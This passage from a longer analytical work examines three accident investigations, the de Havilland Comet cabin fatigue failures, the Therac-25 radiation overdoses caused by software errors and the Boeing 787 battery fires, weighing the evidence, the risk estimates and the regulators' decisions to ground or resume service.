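The RAE used water because it hardly compresses. Compressed air stores a great deal of energy, and a cabin full of it would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, destroying the evidence of where the break began. With water, the pressure falls as soon as the structure opens, so engineers can find the origin, repair the cabin and test it again. The weight of the water would have distorted a fuselage standing on the ground, so the engineers put the cabin in a tank and filled both together, letting the water outside support the water inside. According to the newsreel commentary *Testing the Comet* (1954), the tank was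 112 feet long and the test used 200,000 gallons of water.

Tests on the aircraft G-ALYU, or Yoke Uncle, began in early June. For each simulated flight, the operators pumped extra water into the cabin to reach the normal pressure difference and then let it out, while hydraulic rams bent the wings as gusts would. About every thousand simulated flights, they raised the pressure to 11 psi, a third above normal, as a proving test. They left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, which they had no precise way to measure.

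Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. It failed after about 1,830 more simulated flights in the water tank, or 3,060 in all (3,057 in the report's photo captions). The skin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window during a proving test, which used a higher pressure. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, showing that it had been open for several cycles before it spread rapidly. The higher pressure had therefore caused the failure only slightly early. Percy Walker, the RAE's head of structures, estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service, because the test had left out some loads.

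### Was 3,060 flights short enough?

Yoke Peter had made 1,290 pressurised flights when it broke up, and Yoke Yoke 900. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought this a serious difficulty for the fatigue explanation, because if Yoke Uncle's life was about average, it seemed unlikely that two other Comets would both fail from fatigue at around a third of it. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, Walker called the total flying life of the cabins "very short indeed" but agreed in cross-examination that no failure had occurred in the tank before the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours.

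Walker answered that nominally identical structures vary a great deal. Experience suggested that at high stress the longest life would be at least nine times the shortest, while the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three. For a rough estimate of how likely the two early failures were, suppose that the logarithm of a cabin's life follows a bell curve and that the ninefold range covers about 95 per cent of cabins. If Yoke Uncle was average, with a service life of 2,500 flights, the chance that two given cabins would fail as early as these did is about one in 280. If Yoke Uncle was one standard deviation stronger than average, the chance is about one in 12. In either case, the chance that at least two cabins in the fleet would fail this early is higher, because any two could have been the weak ones.

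Tye was right that the tank test alone proved only that fatigue was possible, because one test can't show where its specimen lies in the range of fatigue lives. He agreed that fatigue would become the most probable cause if investigators could confidently eliminate everything else, and the wreckage from the Elba accident allowed them to do so.

### What the wreckage ruled out

By the end of August 1954 the Royal Navy and Italian fishing boats had recovered about 70 per cent of Yoke Peter by weight. One engine had lost its turbine disc, which resembled the failure that the steel plates were meant to contain. But the other three had cracks in the same part of the turbine hub, which suggested a common cause outside the engines. The engines' maker suspected that the whole wing had pitched violently nose-down while they were running. To test this, its engineers hung an engine from a frame and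 let it swing like a pendulum at full speed. When it turned at nearly 180 degrees a second, the hub broke in the same way. The engine damage was therefore a result of the break-up.

Other evidence showed the order in which the aircraft broke up. Pieces of the cabin had left paint and scratches across both wings in a pattern possible only if the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first. Fire had burned only the centre of the wing, and had started after the cabin burst. The RAE launched wooden models that broke up in the air and found that the pieces fell much as the wreckage had. *Comet Crash Inquiry*, a press report of October 1954, describes another reconstruction, in which Hall's staff burst a transparent model cabin with dummy passengers inside.

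After the tank failure, the RAE reasoned that the burst would have thrown pieces of cabin clear, so it widened the search along the flight path. An Italian boat then trawled up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio direction-finding aerials. The first fracture had run through the corners of these windows, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside one of them. The aircraft in the tank had suffered the same type of failure at a different opening.

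The court heard one rival theory, from Bruno Jablonsky, a specialist in wooden propellers, who blamed the glue that held stiffening strips to the skin. He argued that during a climb the skin cooled so much faster than the strips that the joint would shear, and he assumed a temperature difference of up to 70°C. The RAE measured about 10°C in flight tests, but only in steady cruising, and the court accepted that this weakened the comparison. It rejected the theory mainly because the same glue had worked well in other aircraft and Yoke Uncle's joints were still sound after 3,521 hours of service and the tank test.

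The RAE found three defects elsewhere in the aircraft. The wing had poor resistance to fatigue, vented fuel could collect near the jet pipes, and refuelling could damage the outer tanks. The wreckage showed that none of them had caused the Elba accident. A thorough search of a new aircraft will probably always find such faults, and they are worth repairing, but finding them doesn't explain the crash.

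### Why the 1953 test misled de Havilland

The Comet's original certification did not include the fatigue test that later reassured everyone. The rules then required only that pressure cabins withstand up to twice their working pressure. De Havilland had designed for more than this, and both the company and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin which survived double pressure would not suffer fatigue at normal pressure. In July 1953, while regulators were drafting new fatigue rules, the company began repeatedly pressurising a front section of cabin that had already been through about 2,000 cycles. It completed about 16,000 more before a fatigue crack at a window corner ended the test in September. The margin looked ample because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

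The specimen was the one de Havilland had already used in its strength tests, at up to twice the working pressure. From measurements on Yoke Uncle, the RAE later estimated the stress at the edge of a window at 43,000 psi under normal pressure. Doubling the pressure should have raised the stress to 86,000 psi and torn the metal, which breaks at about 65,000 psi. Instead, the metal at the window corner stretched permanently, while the skin around it stretched elastically. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. On later cycles the corner started in compression and reached a lower peak tension, which greatly lengthened its fatigue life.

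Airline Comets had never been subjected to pressures as high as the test specimen had. The highest pressure applied to Yoke Uncle before it failed was 11 psi, in the proving tests, which was too low to give the same protection. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that overloading might lengthen the specimen's life, but he thought the margin was so large that the effect didn't matter.

The FAA attributes the specimen's long life largely to the overload, while Cohen's court called the overload "at any rate a partial explanation". The court's caution seems right, because the test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have altered the stress there, and because fatigue life varies between specimens. In 1956 the British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests.

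### The findings of 1955

The court reported on 1 February 1955 that fatigue of the pressure cabin had caused the Elba accident. It gave no positive answer for Naples because there was almost no wreckage, and said only that the similar circumstances made the same cause "at least possible". The minister kept to this distinction when he reported the findings to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1955). Many later accounts go beyond the evidence by describing both accidents as proven fatigue failures.

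The court blamed nobody for the design, because de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice. It also found no fault with the decision to resume flights in March 1954. It reasoned that only one Comet accident was unexplained at the time, that no country routinely grounded an aircraft type after one unexplained loss, and that the experts had dealt with every feature they considered dangerous.

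The argument from common practice is weaker than it looks because it relies on a rule about when to ground a fleet. BOAC had already stopped its Comet services, and the question in March was what evidence should be enough to start them again.

### Where the cracks began

The court thought the fracture in Yoke Peter probably began at the bolt hole near the rear right-hand corner of an aerial window, where experts had found fatigue. The other possible origin was the opposite corner of the same window, where workers had accidentally cracked a reinforcing plate during construction. They had followed normal practice by drilling a small hole at the end of the crack to stop it spreading. Nobody could identify fatigue at that spot, but the court did not exclude it.

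The alternative has had supporters since. In IMechE's *Readers letters*, a former junior member of the RAE team recalls senior colleagues telling him that cracks formed at the corners of a roof opening during manufacture. This second-hand memory is weak evidence. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, used fracture mechanics, the mathematics of how cracks grow, to estimate the size of the initial defects.

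If a manufacturing crack started the fracture, Yoke Peter had an additional fault that other Comets may not have shared, and better repairs might have kept it flying longer. But Yoke Uncle failed at a different window, and there was no evidence that such a crack contributed. A metallurgist told the inquiry that he saw no need to pursue "the last final speck" that set off the failure, because several places were close to failing. The shared cause was the high stress around the openings, where any small flaw could determine which corner failed first.

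The Comet's square windows concentrated stress, and popular accounts usually blame them for the crashes. UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes* notes that modern airliners have round or oval windows. But according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*, the later Comet 2 had rounded windows and still developed fatigue cracks in pressure tests, this time starting at rivet holes. It is therefore doubtful that changing the window shape alone would have solved the problem. De Havilland proposed thicker skin as well as redesigned openings, to keep the general stress low enough that small flaws would not matter. That redesign passes the same-fix test regardless of where the first crack began.

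### What the experts could have known in March 1954

It would be unfair to judge the March decision by the tank result, the aerial windows or the stress at the corners, because those findings all came later. But metal fatigue was already a known idea. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the Crown's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. De Havilland also knew that its own cabin specimen had eventually cracked at a window corner, and that the specimen had been overloaded first. Italian doctors who examined the victims found injuries from explosive decompression. This evidence did not establish cabin fatigue, but it gave some reason to test the cabin again.

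Hall's tank shows roughly how long such a test would have taken. Less than twelve weeks after Hall ordered the tank, Yoke Uncle had failed in it and the RAE had redirected the search for wreckage. At the same pace, a test ordered the day after the Elba crash would have produced a result around the end of March. This comparison relies on hindsight, because the RAE worked that fast only after a second disaster, and in January several other tests would have looked more urgent.

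The authorities can more fairly be criticized for accepting a long list of repairs in place of a diagnosis. The repairs could protect passengers only if the true cause was among those the committee had thought of, and nobody had evidence that it was. The authorities also relied on a few test flights, which could not reveal a fault that takes about a thousand flights to appear. Static pressure tests were little better, since Yoke Peter had passed one at 11 psi two months before it broke up, and Yoke Yoke passed one in February, less than two months before it was lost.

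The case for resuming flights was that waiting had no obvious end. In March few people expected the navy to recover as much of Yoke Peter as it did. But the navy had already raised the engines and the centre of the wing that month, and keeping the Comets grounded for a few more weeks would probably have given investigators enough time to rule out the engines, which the committee suspected most. BOAC would then have had to decide whether to fly the Comet again with the most likely explanation for the crash eliminated.

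## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with a beam of radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died as a result. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), first blamed a switch and later found two different errors in the software. There was no official inquiry. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

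### The turntable and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam, which went straight to the patient. For deeper tumours, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. In a third position, it held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the machine would fire the X-ray-strength beam without the target and filter in place.

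AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, was based on a machine that could work without a computer. It had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented unsafe operation, and separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of these devices with software checks. One programmer wrote the software, reusing routines from the earlier machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

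The Therac-25 often stopped for harmless reasons. After a minor fault it only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing the P key, up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain.

### Marietta and Hamilton, 1985

The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. A woman being treated after breast cancer surgery felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that he had burned her, which he said was impossible. Nobody knows what the console displayed, because the machine's printout was disabled. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. He asked AECL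 whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later AECL's engineers answered that it could not, and the company changed nothing.

On 26 July, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down five seconds into a treatment. The console displayed "H-tilt", "no dose" and a treatment pause. The operator pressed P to proceed, got the same result, and kept trying until the machine locked itself after the fifth pause. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November, but the autopsy noted that the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement.

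AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected that one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position had failed briefly. When they wired in that fault, they found that a single broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous position, and that the pin that locked the turntable could engage when the turntable was far out of place. AECL redesigned the position signal to tolerate the failure of any one switch and added a software check that the turntable was moving. It then told hospitals that the new system was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

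The company was much less certain when it reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch had been inconclusive.

In September, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended that AECL install a potentiometer, a sensor to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's radiation regulator also asked for an independent interlock, and for dose-rate faults to lock the machine instead of pausing it. AECL did not install an interlock at that time and only reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

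### Where the 100,000 may have come from

Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have started from the failure probability of a microswitch, typically about 1 in 100,000, and combined it with the other interlocks. If one switch failure could cause an overdose before the change, and two independent failures were needed afterwards, the probability would fall by exactly five orders of magnitude, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. This is only a guess about AECL's method, but an engineer could reach that figure this way without knowing anything about what happened at Hamilton.

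A calculation like this covers only overdoses caused by the switches. If the switches account for a fraction *f* of the total overdose risk, even perfect switches would make the machine only 1/(1 − *f*) times safer. If *f* is 99 per cent, the limit is 100 times. For the machine to become 100,000 times safer, the switches would have to account for at least 99.999 per cent of the risk, and AECL had not shown that the switches had caused even one overdose.

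AECL's figure for the improvement in safety misled staff at the hospital in Yakima, Washington, where the modifications were complete by 6 September 1985. In December a woman treated there developed red stripes across her hip. Leveson and Turner report no warning at the console. The staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In February 1986 AECL sent two pages of reasons why its machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown, and AECL made no change. The hospital's physicist later explained that staff had not believed in an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement in safety.

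The Yakima machine already had the new switch logic, so if AECL had recognised the injury there as an overdose, it would have had good evidence against its diagnosis. The loss of the second Comet had been equally good evidence that the modifications made after the Elba crash were not enough.

### The timing error at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned quickly to the bottom of the screen. The console displayed "beam ready". When she started the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, and the same thing happened. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt a violent shock from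 the first dose and was getting up to find help when the second hit him, and he died five months later.

The dose reading was low because the beam had saturated the measuring instruments. The message was not much help either. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected such messages to be used only during internal development.

Two AECL engineers ran tests for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found no such fault, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April with the machine unchanged. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. The patient had received an overdose and died three weeks later.

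The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and went through the keystrokes with the operator. They found that the malfunction depended on how fast she edited the prescription. With practice, Hager could produce it whenever he wanted. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Slow typing probably also explains why the company's tests in March had found nothing. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

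The computer needed about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. The program was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first magnet. An operator who finished editing within the eight seconds could therefore change the letter on the screen without changing the beam. A different part of the program did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine then fired a beam set for X-rays with no target in its path. A related flaw made this easier, because the program recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line but not whether it had moved away.

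In a letter on 15 April, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath. The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May and objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In June AECL proposed a software correction and a circuit to cut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse. By September it was claiming that its plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude".

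### The counter at Yakima

Hospitals were still waiting for these changes on 17 January 1987, when the machine at Yakima overdosed another patient. The operator had used the light on the turntable to position the patient and then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment. The console displayed "beam ready", but after the operator started the beam, it showed no dose and the machine paused. The operator pressed P. The machine stopped again with the message "flatness", and the patient reported a burning feeling in his chest. He may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

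AECL checked the hardware for a week before it found the error in the software. During setup, the program ran one routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had given the "set" command during one of these passes, and the beam came on while the mirror was still in its path. AECL corrected the error by setting the counter to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one.

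This time the regulators required more than a software correction. In February the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, advice that stood until August. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous faults. The agency already knew of two more features that might accidentally expose a patient. It demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL's final plan of July 1987 included one, along with the single-pulse circuit and the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier.

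### Two bugs or one defect?

The two known faults were separate in the code. Correcting the editing error would not have fixed the counter, and vice versa. Leveson and Turner do describe both as race conditions, which are errors that depend on the exact order in which parts of a program run, and they criticise the software for letting several tasks share memory without proper coordination. However, better coordination alone would not have stopped a one-byte counter from rolling over. A complete rewrite might have removed both bugs, though it could also have introduced new ones.

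Nobody knows which faults caused the other three overdoses. Ed Miller of the FDA thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident. The consoles give this some support because both displayed no dose, as expected if the turntable was at the mirror, where no instrument measured the beam. At Tyler, the console showed a small dose. The matching stripes on the two Yakima patients are weaker evidence that their accidents had the same cause, since the stripes probably came from slots in a tray below the beam and would look the same whichever bug was responsible.

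The argument for a shared cause is that no independent barrier protected patients from software errors. Leveson and Turner write that "there will always be another bug", so a safe machine has to remain safe when its software fails. The same-fix test needs a more specific change than "an independent barrier", and AECL's final plan included one, an interlock tied to the bending magnet that required the target and filter to be in place for X-rays. The table applies the test to this interlock and three other changes, using the accidents whose causes are known.

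| Change | The two Tyler overdoses | Yakima, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the program notice fast edits | Prevents both | No effect |
| Stop the counter from reaching zero | No effect | Prevents it |
| Lock the machine after every malfunction | Spares the first patient a second dose, but does not help the second patient | Leaves a dose of 4,000 to 5,000 rads |
| Block an X-ray beam unless the target and filter are in place | Should prevent both | Should prevent it |

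Only the interlock would have prevented all three overdoses. A simpler device that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the mirror position would have prevented the Yakima overdose but not the two at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam was wrong for that position.

An AECL manager claimed that the changes already planned after Tyler would also have prevented the Yakima overdose. If true, this would strongly support the shared-cause argument, because AECL had chosen those changes before anyone knew about the counter. But the planned single-pulse circuit relied on the instruments that measured the beam, and none of them was in place in the mirror position, so it is unclear whether the circuit would have worked at Yakima.

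### What the Therac-20 comparison can show

The best evidence for the argument comes from a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, which a radiation therapy school used for teaching. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented with the odd ways students edited prescriptions. He traced the blown fuses to the same bug that had caused the overdoses at Tyler, but the Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on. Leveson's retrospective, *The Therac-25* (2017), concludes that whether software is safe depends on the machine it controls.

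Borger found the Tyler bug in the Therac-20, but there is no similar evidence about the counter. The absence of known injuries is weak evidence on its own, because US hospitals did not have to report medical device accidents at the time. The blown fuses are stronger evidence, since they show the protective circuits stopping the error caused by the Tyler bug.

The same bug also made the Therac-20 go wrong, perhaps more often than the Therac-25. The Therac-20 had interlocks, so their absence can't be why the software set up the beam incorrectly. If investigators define the failure as a wrongly prepared beam, the Therac-25 had at least two separate faults, and an interlock would only have contained their effects. If they define it as an overdose, the missing interlock is a shared cause of the three overdoses that have been explained, because it would have prevented them by keeping the beam off.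 Locking the machine after each malfunction would only have made the overdoses less severe, since it would have stopped the second dose but not the first.

Overdoses were the relevant failure for a regulator deciding whether hospitals could keep using the machine. But the software would still have needed repairs even with the interlock, because a machine that keeps shutting down can't treat patients reliably. Leveson and Turner would also object to treating the missing interlock as the whole explanation. They blame AECL's poor follow-up of reported injuries, its software practices and its trust in unrealistic risk figures, none of which an interlock would have corrected.

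A safeguard can also hide the faults it protects against. The Chicago centre had been replacing fuses ever since it acquired its Therac-20, and nobody looked for a software error until patients had died in Texas. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the same protection, and the company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse.

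## The Boeing 787 battery fires, 2013 to 2014

In January 2013, batteries on two Boeing 787s failed within nine days of each other, about 16 months after an airline received the first 787. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide and let it fly again in April, although nobody knew what had started either failure. The fullest account is *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

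### Boston and Takamatsu

On 7 January a Japan Airlines 787, delivered 18 days earlier, was parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. After the passengers and crew had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the rear cabin. In the equipment bay below, a mechanic found two small flames on the case of the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one had a minor burn.

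AVweb's *787 Fire Traced To APU Battery* reported that other 787s had recently developed electrical faults and that Boeing's chief executive maintained such problems were typical of a new model. On 11 January the FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems but let the planes keep flying.

Five days later an All Nippon Airways 787 had just climbed above 32,000 feet over Japan when its pilots received a smoke warning. They landed at Takamatsu, where four of the 137 people on board were slightly injured on the escape slides. This time the main battery, at the front of the aircraft, had failed. It was the same model as the APU battery, with eight lithium-ion cells. The Japanese company GS Yuasa made both batteries for Thales, a French firm that Boeing had hired to design part of the electrical system. The two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day, and the FAA and other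 regulators then grounded the rest of the 50-plane fleet.

### Two failures in 52,000 hours

Boeing's safety assessment had estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing smoke or electrolyte, about once in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the fleet had flown 51,662 hours, or about 52,000. The expected number of failures was therefore 0.0052, and the Poisson formula used earlier gives

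P(2 or more) = 1 − exp(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

At the rate Boeing claimed, the chance of two failures in the hours flown was about one in 74,000. The chance stays small however the hours are counted. Adding about 6,000 hours of test flights raises it to one in 60,000, and applying Boeing's rate to each of the two batteries separately raises it to about one in 19,000. Given two failures in the hours flown, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one venting every 213,000 hours to one every 7,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is about 47 times the one Boeing claimed.

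The count refuted Boeing's estimate but did not show whether the two batteries had failed for the same reason or where the estimate had gone wrong. GS Yuasa had derived the estimated rate from about 14,000 of its industrial cells, none of which had failed. When no failures occur, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the hours of use. To support Boeing's figure, GS Yuasa would have needed about 30 million battery-hours, or 240 million cell-hours, without a failure. In continuous use, 14,000 cells would accumulate that total in two years, so the sample may have been large enough. The estimate was weak because it assumed that cells on an aircraft would fail no more often than cells in industrial use, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two sets of conditions.

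There had also been warnings in the laboratory. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at the company designing the charger, and in July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system. Engineers suspected an internal short circuit both times. After each event, GS Yuasa and Thales added protection against incorrect charging. These changes addressed particular kinds of misuse, and the NTSB later found no sign that the Boston battery had been overcharged or overdischarged.

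### How one cell sets off the next

Each cell contains three flattened rolls of metal foil. A plastic film separates the positive foil from the negative, and a flammable liquid carries charge between them. If the foils make electrical contact, current flows through that point and heats it. The film melts at about 130°C, which lets more of the foil touch. The other two rolls, wired in parallel with the damaged one, also discharge into it. Chemical reactions then add heat faster than the cell can lose it. Engineers call this self-sustaining rise in temperature *thermal runaway*.

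Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company working for the NTSB, deliberately caused short circuits in single cells. In one test the cell reached about 65°C after five seconds, 260°C after 27 seconds and 320°C after a minute and a half.

Heat can reach neighbouring cells through the thin plastic sheets between them, and current can also spread the damage. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *JTSB Safety Recommendation to the FAA* (2014), it is very likely that cell 6 of the Takamatsu battery failed first and then touched a metal brace bar. An earth (ground) wire connected the battery case to the aircraft, so the contact allowed high currents to flow. In one UL test, an earthed battery discharged uncontrollably in this way, including through cells that the original short circuit had not damaged.

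### Why the certification tests missed it

Boeing knew that thermal runaway might spread from cell to cell, but concluded, mainly from one test in November 2006, that it would not. In that test, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a cell of a preproduction battery. The cell released smoke and warmed its neighbours, but none of them vented. After the 2013 failures, UL and the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) ran similar tests under other conditions. The NTSB report gives the results of all six tests.

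| Nail test | Battery case earthed? | Temperature | Did other cells go into thermal runaway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10 to 15°C | No |
| UL | Yes | About 11 to 14°C | No |
| UL | No | 70°C | Yes, all of them |
| JTSB | No | 30°C | No |
| JTSB | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

The failure spread in an unearthed battery at 70°C, the maximum operating temperature, and in an earthed one at 30°C. GS Yuasa had tested a cool battery without an earth wire, so its test included neither the heat nor the earth connection. UL's cool, earthed battery also lost only one cell, perhaps because its earth wire melted within 30 seconds and cut off the current. The aircraft had other paths to earth that UL's test left out. Each condition was tested only once, so the table shows that the failure can spread but not how often it will.

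In a special condition for the 787, the FAA required the battery design to prevent self-sustaining increases in temperature, but it did not require a thermal runaway test. In its safety assessment, Boeing treated overcharging as the only known way to cause a fire and assumed, without saying so, that runaway would stay within one cell. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA could have challenged that assumption more easily if Boeing had stated it.

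### What started the short circuits

The NTSB concluded that the Boston failure began with a short circuit inside cell 5 or cell 6. The heat damage pointed to cell 6, while the recorded voltage and the melted connections fitted cell 5 better. Heat had destroyed too much of the cells for investigators to tell what caused the short circuit, and laboratory tests did not settle the question. At Takamatsu, the JTSB considered cell 6 very likely to have failed first, but it identified no specific cause either, according to FlightGlobal.

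Manufacturing defects were one possible cause. When NTSB staff visited GS Yuasa's factory, they saw workers flatten the rolls in a way that wrinkled the foil, and weld close to open cells, which could let metal particles in. The company's X-ray scans were too coarse to show small defects. In the Boston aircraft's other battery, investigators found silvery deposits containing lithium beside the wrinkles. Lithium metal can grow through the plastic film and cause a short circuit. However, wrinkles alone can't explain why the Boston battery failed, because scans of five comparison batteries found wrinkled or separated layers in every cell, and none of those cells had gone into thermal runaway.

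Poor electrical joints were another possible cause. When UL simulated repeated APU starts, the rivets on one cell reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the film. This would explain Boston better than Takamatsu, where the battery that failed was the main battery, which was not used to start the APU.

The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, disputed parts of this evidence in comments that the NTSB printed with its report. It said that UL's APU tests had drawn more power than Boeing's specification allowed, and that nobody had proved that the deposits contained metallic lithium. It also called the short circuit a "way point" rather than a root cause, and asked the NTSB to state in its formal conclusions that the root cause was unknown. Thales was advising the BEA, so the objections to UL's tests came partly from an interested company, but Boeing and the FAA were also parties to the NTSB's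 investigation. The BEA was right about the root cause, because the short circuit was a proximate cause and investigators had not found the condition that produced it.

### Who was responsible

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not requiring a design that could withstand the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. It criticised GS Yuasa's manufacturing in a separate finding but left it out of the probable cause. That seems fair, because the evidence showed that the battery could not contain a short circuit, but nobody had traced the short circuit to a manufacturing defect. Of the NTSB's 18 new recommendations, 15 went to the FAA (four of them about flight recorders), two to Boeing and one to GS Yuasa.

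The JTSB also named the test programme as a possible contributing factor, because the development test had not reproduced how the battery was installed on the aircraft. AINonline (2014) reports that the Japanese investigators suggested low temperature as another possible factor.

Supervision of the factory had also been weak. Thales had audited GS Yuasa twice and found no problems in how it made the cells. Boeing and the FAA had not audited it before the failures. GS Yuasa had not been selected under the FAA's system for choosing which suppliers to inspect, because the agency classed the battery as redundant equipment.

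Investigators could not apply the same-fix test to the two short circuits because they did not know what change would have prevented either one, but they could apply it to the spread of damage between cells. A battery that confined the damage to one cell would have made both events much less serious, whether or not the short circuits had the same origin. The lack of containment was therefore a shared cause in the same sense as the missing interlock on the Therac-25.

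### The remedy of April 2013

The FAA approved Boeing's changes on 19 April 2013 and made them compulsory a week later. They had three aims:

1. To make a cell less likely to overheat, Boeing wrapped each cell in electrical insulation, secured the terminals with locking nuts and improved the drainage of condensation. It also narrowed the battery's voltage range, changed the charger and tightened manufacturing checks.
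2. To stop one failed cell from damaging the others, it added insulation between the cells and around the wiring, and put vents in the battery case.
3. To protect the aircraft if several cells failed anyway, it placed the battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure. If pressure built up, a disc would burst and release the gas through a titanium duct to the outside.

Ethiopian Airlines flew the first passengers on a modified 787 on 27 April, according to AINonline. The JTSB did not publish its findings until September 2014, and the NTSB published its own that November.

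### Flying without a known cause

The best argument for resuming flights was that the enclosure, unlike the Comet modifications of 1954, did not depend on finding the right cause. A steel box with a vent should protect the aircraft from a battery fire whether the fire starts with a wrinkle, a metal particle or a bad rivet. Engineers could also test it by forcing a battery to fail instead of waiting for a rare fault. Developers of AI agents use similar reasoning when they run a model in a sandbox.

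Containment also raises the probability of a shared defect at which grounding a fleet is justified. In the earlier example, missing a shared defect would do 19 times as much harm as a needless stop, so the threshold was 5 per cent. If an enclosure makes the two harms equal, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Regulators could therefore reasonably end the grounding even if they still thought a shared defect quite likely.

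There were still good reasons for caution. According to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*, the NTSB had criticised Boeing and the FAA early in the investigation for underestimating the failure rate, and had called for them to reconsider the design. Boeing and the FAA were now vouching for the remedy. A box can keep smoke out of the cabin, but a defect common to both batteries could still disable both. The companies also had less reason to keep looking for the cause once the aircraft were earning money again.

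The first of these concerns weakened over time. The NTSB later wrote that the tests Boeing described for the new battery were consistent with the NTSB's recommendations, which called for forcing a cell into thermal runaway under the most severe conditions. Boeing had not run such a test before the original battery entered service.

### The cell that vented at Narita

On 14 January 2014 a technician in the cockpit of a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita, near Tokyo, saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage. The aircraft had the redesigned battery, which had been in use for 2,686 flight hours. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that cell 5 had overheated and vented, probably because of another internal short circuit.

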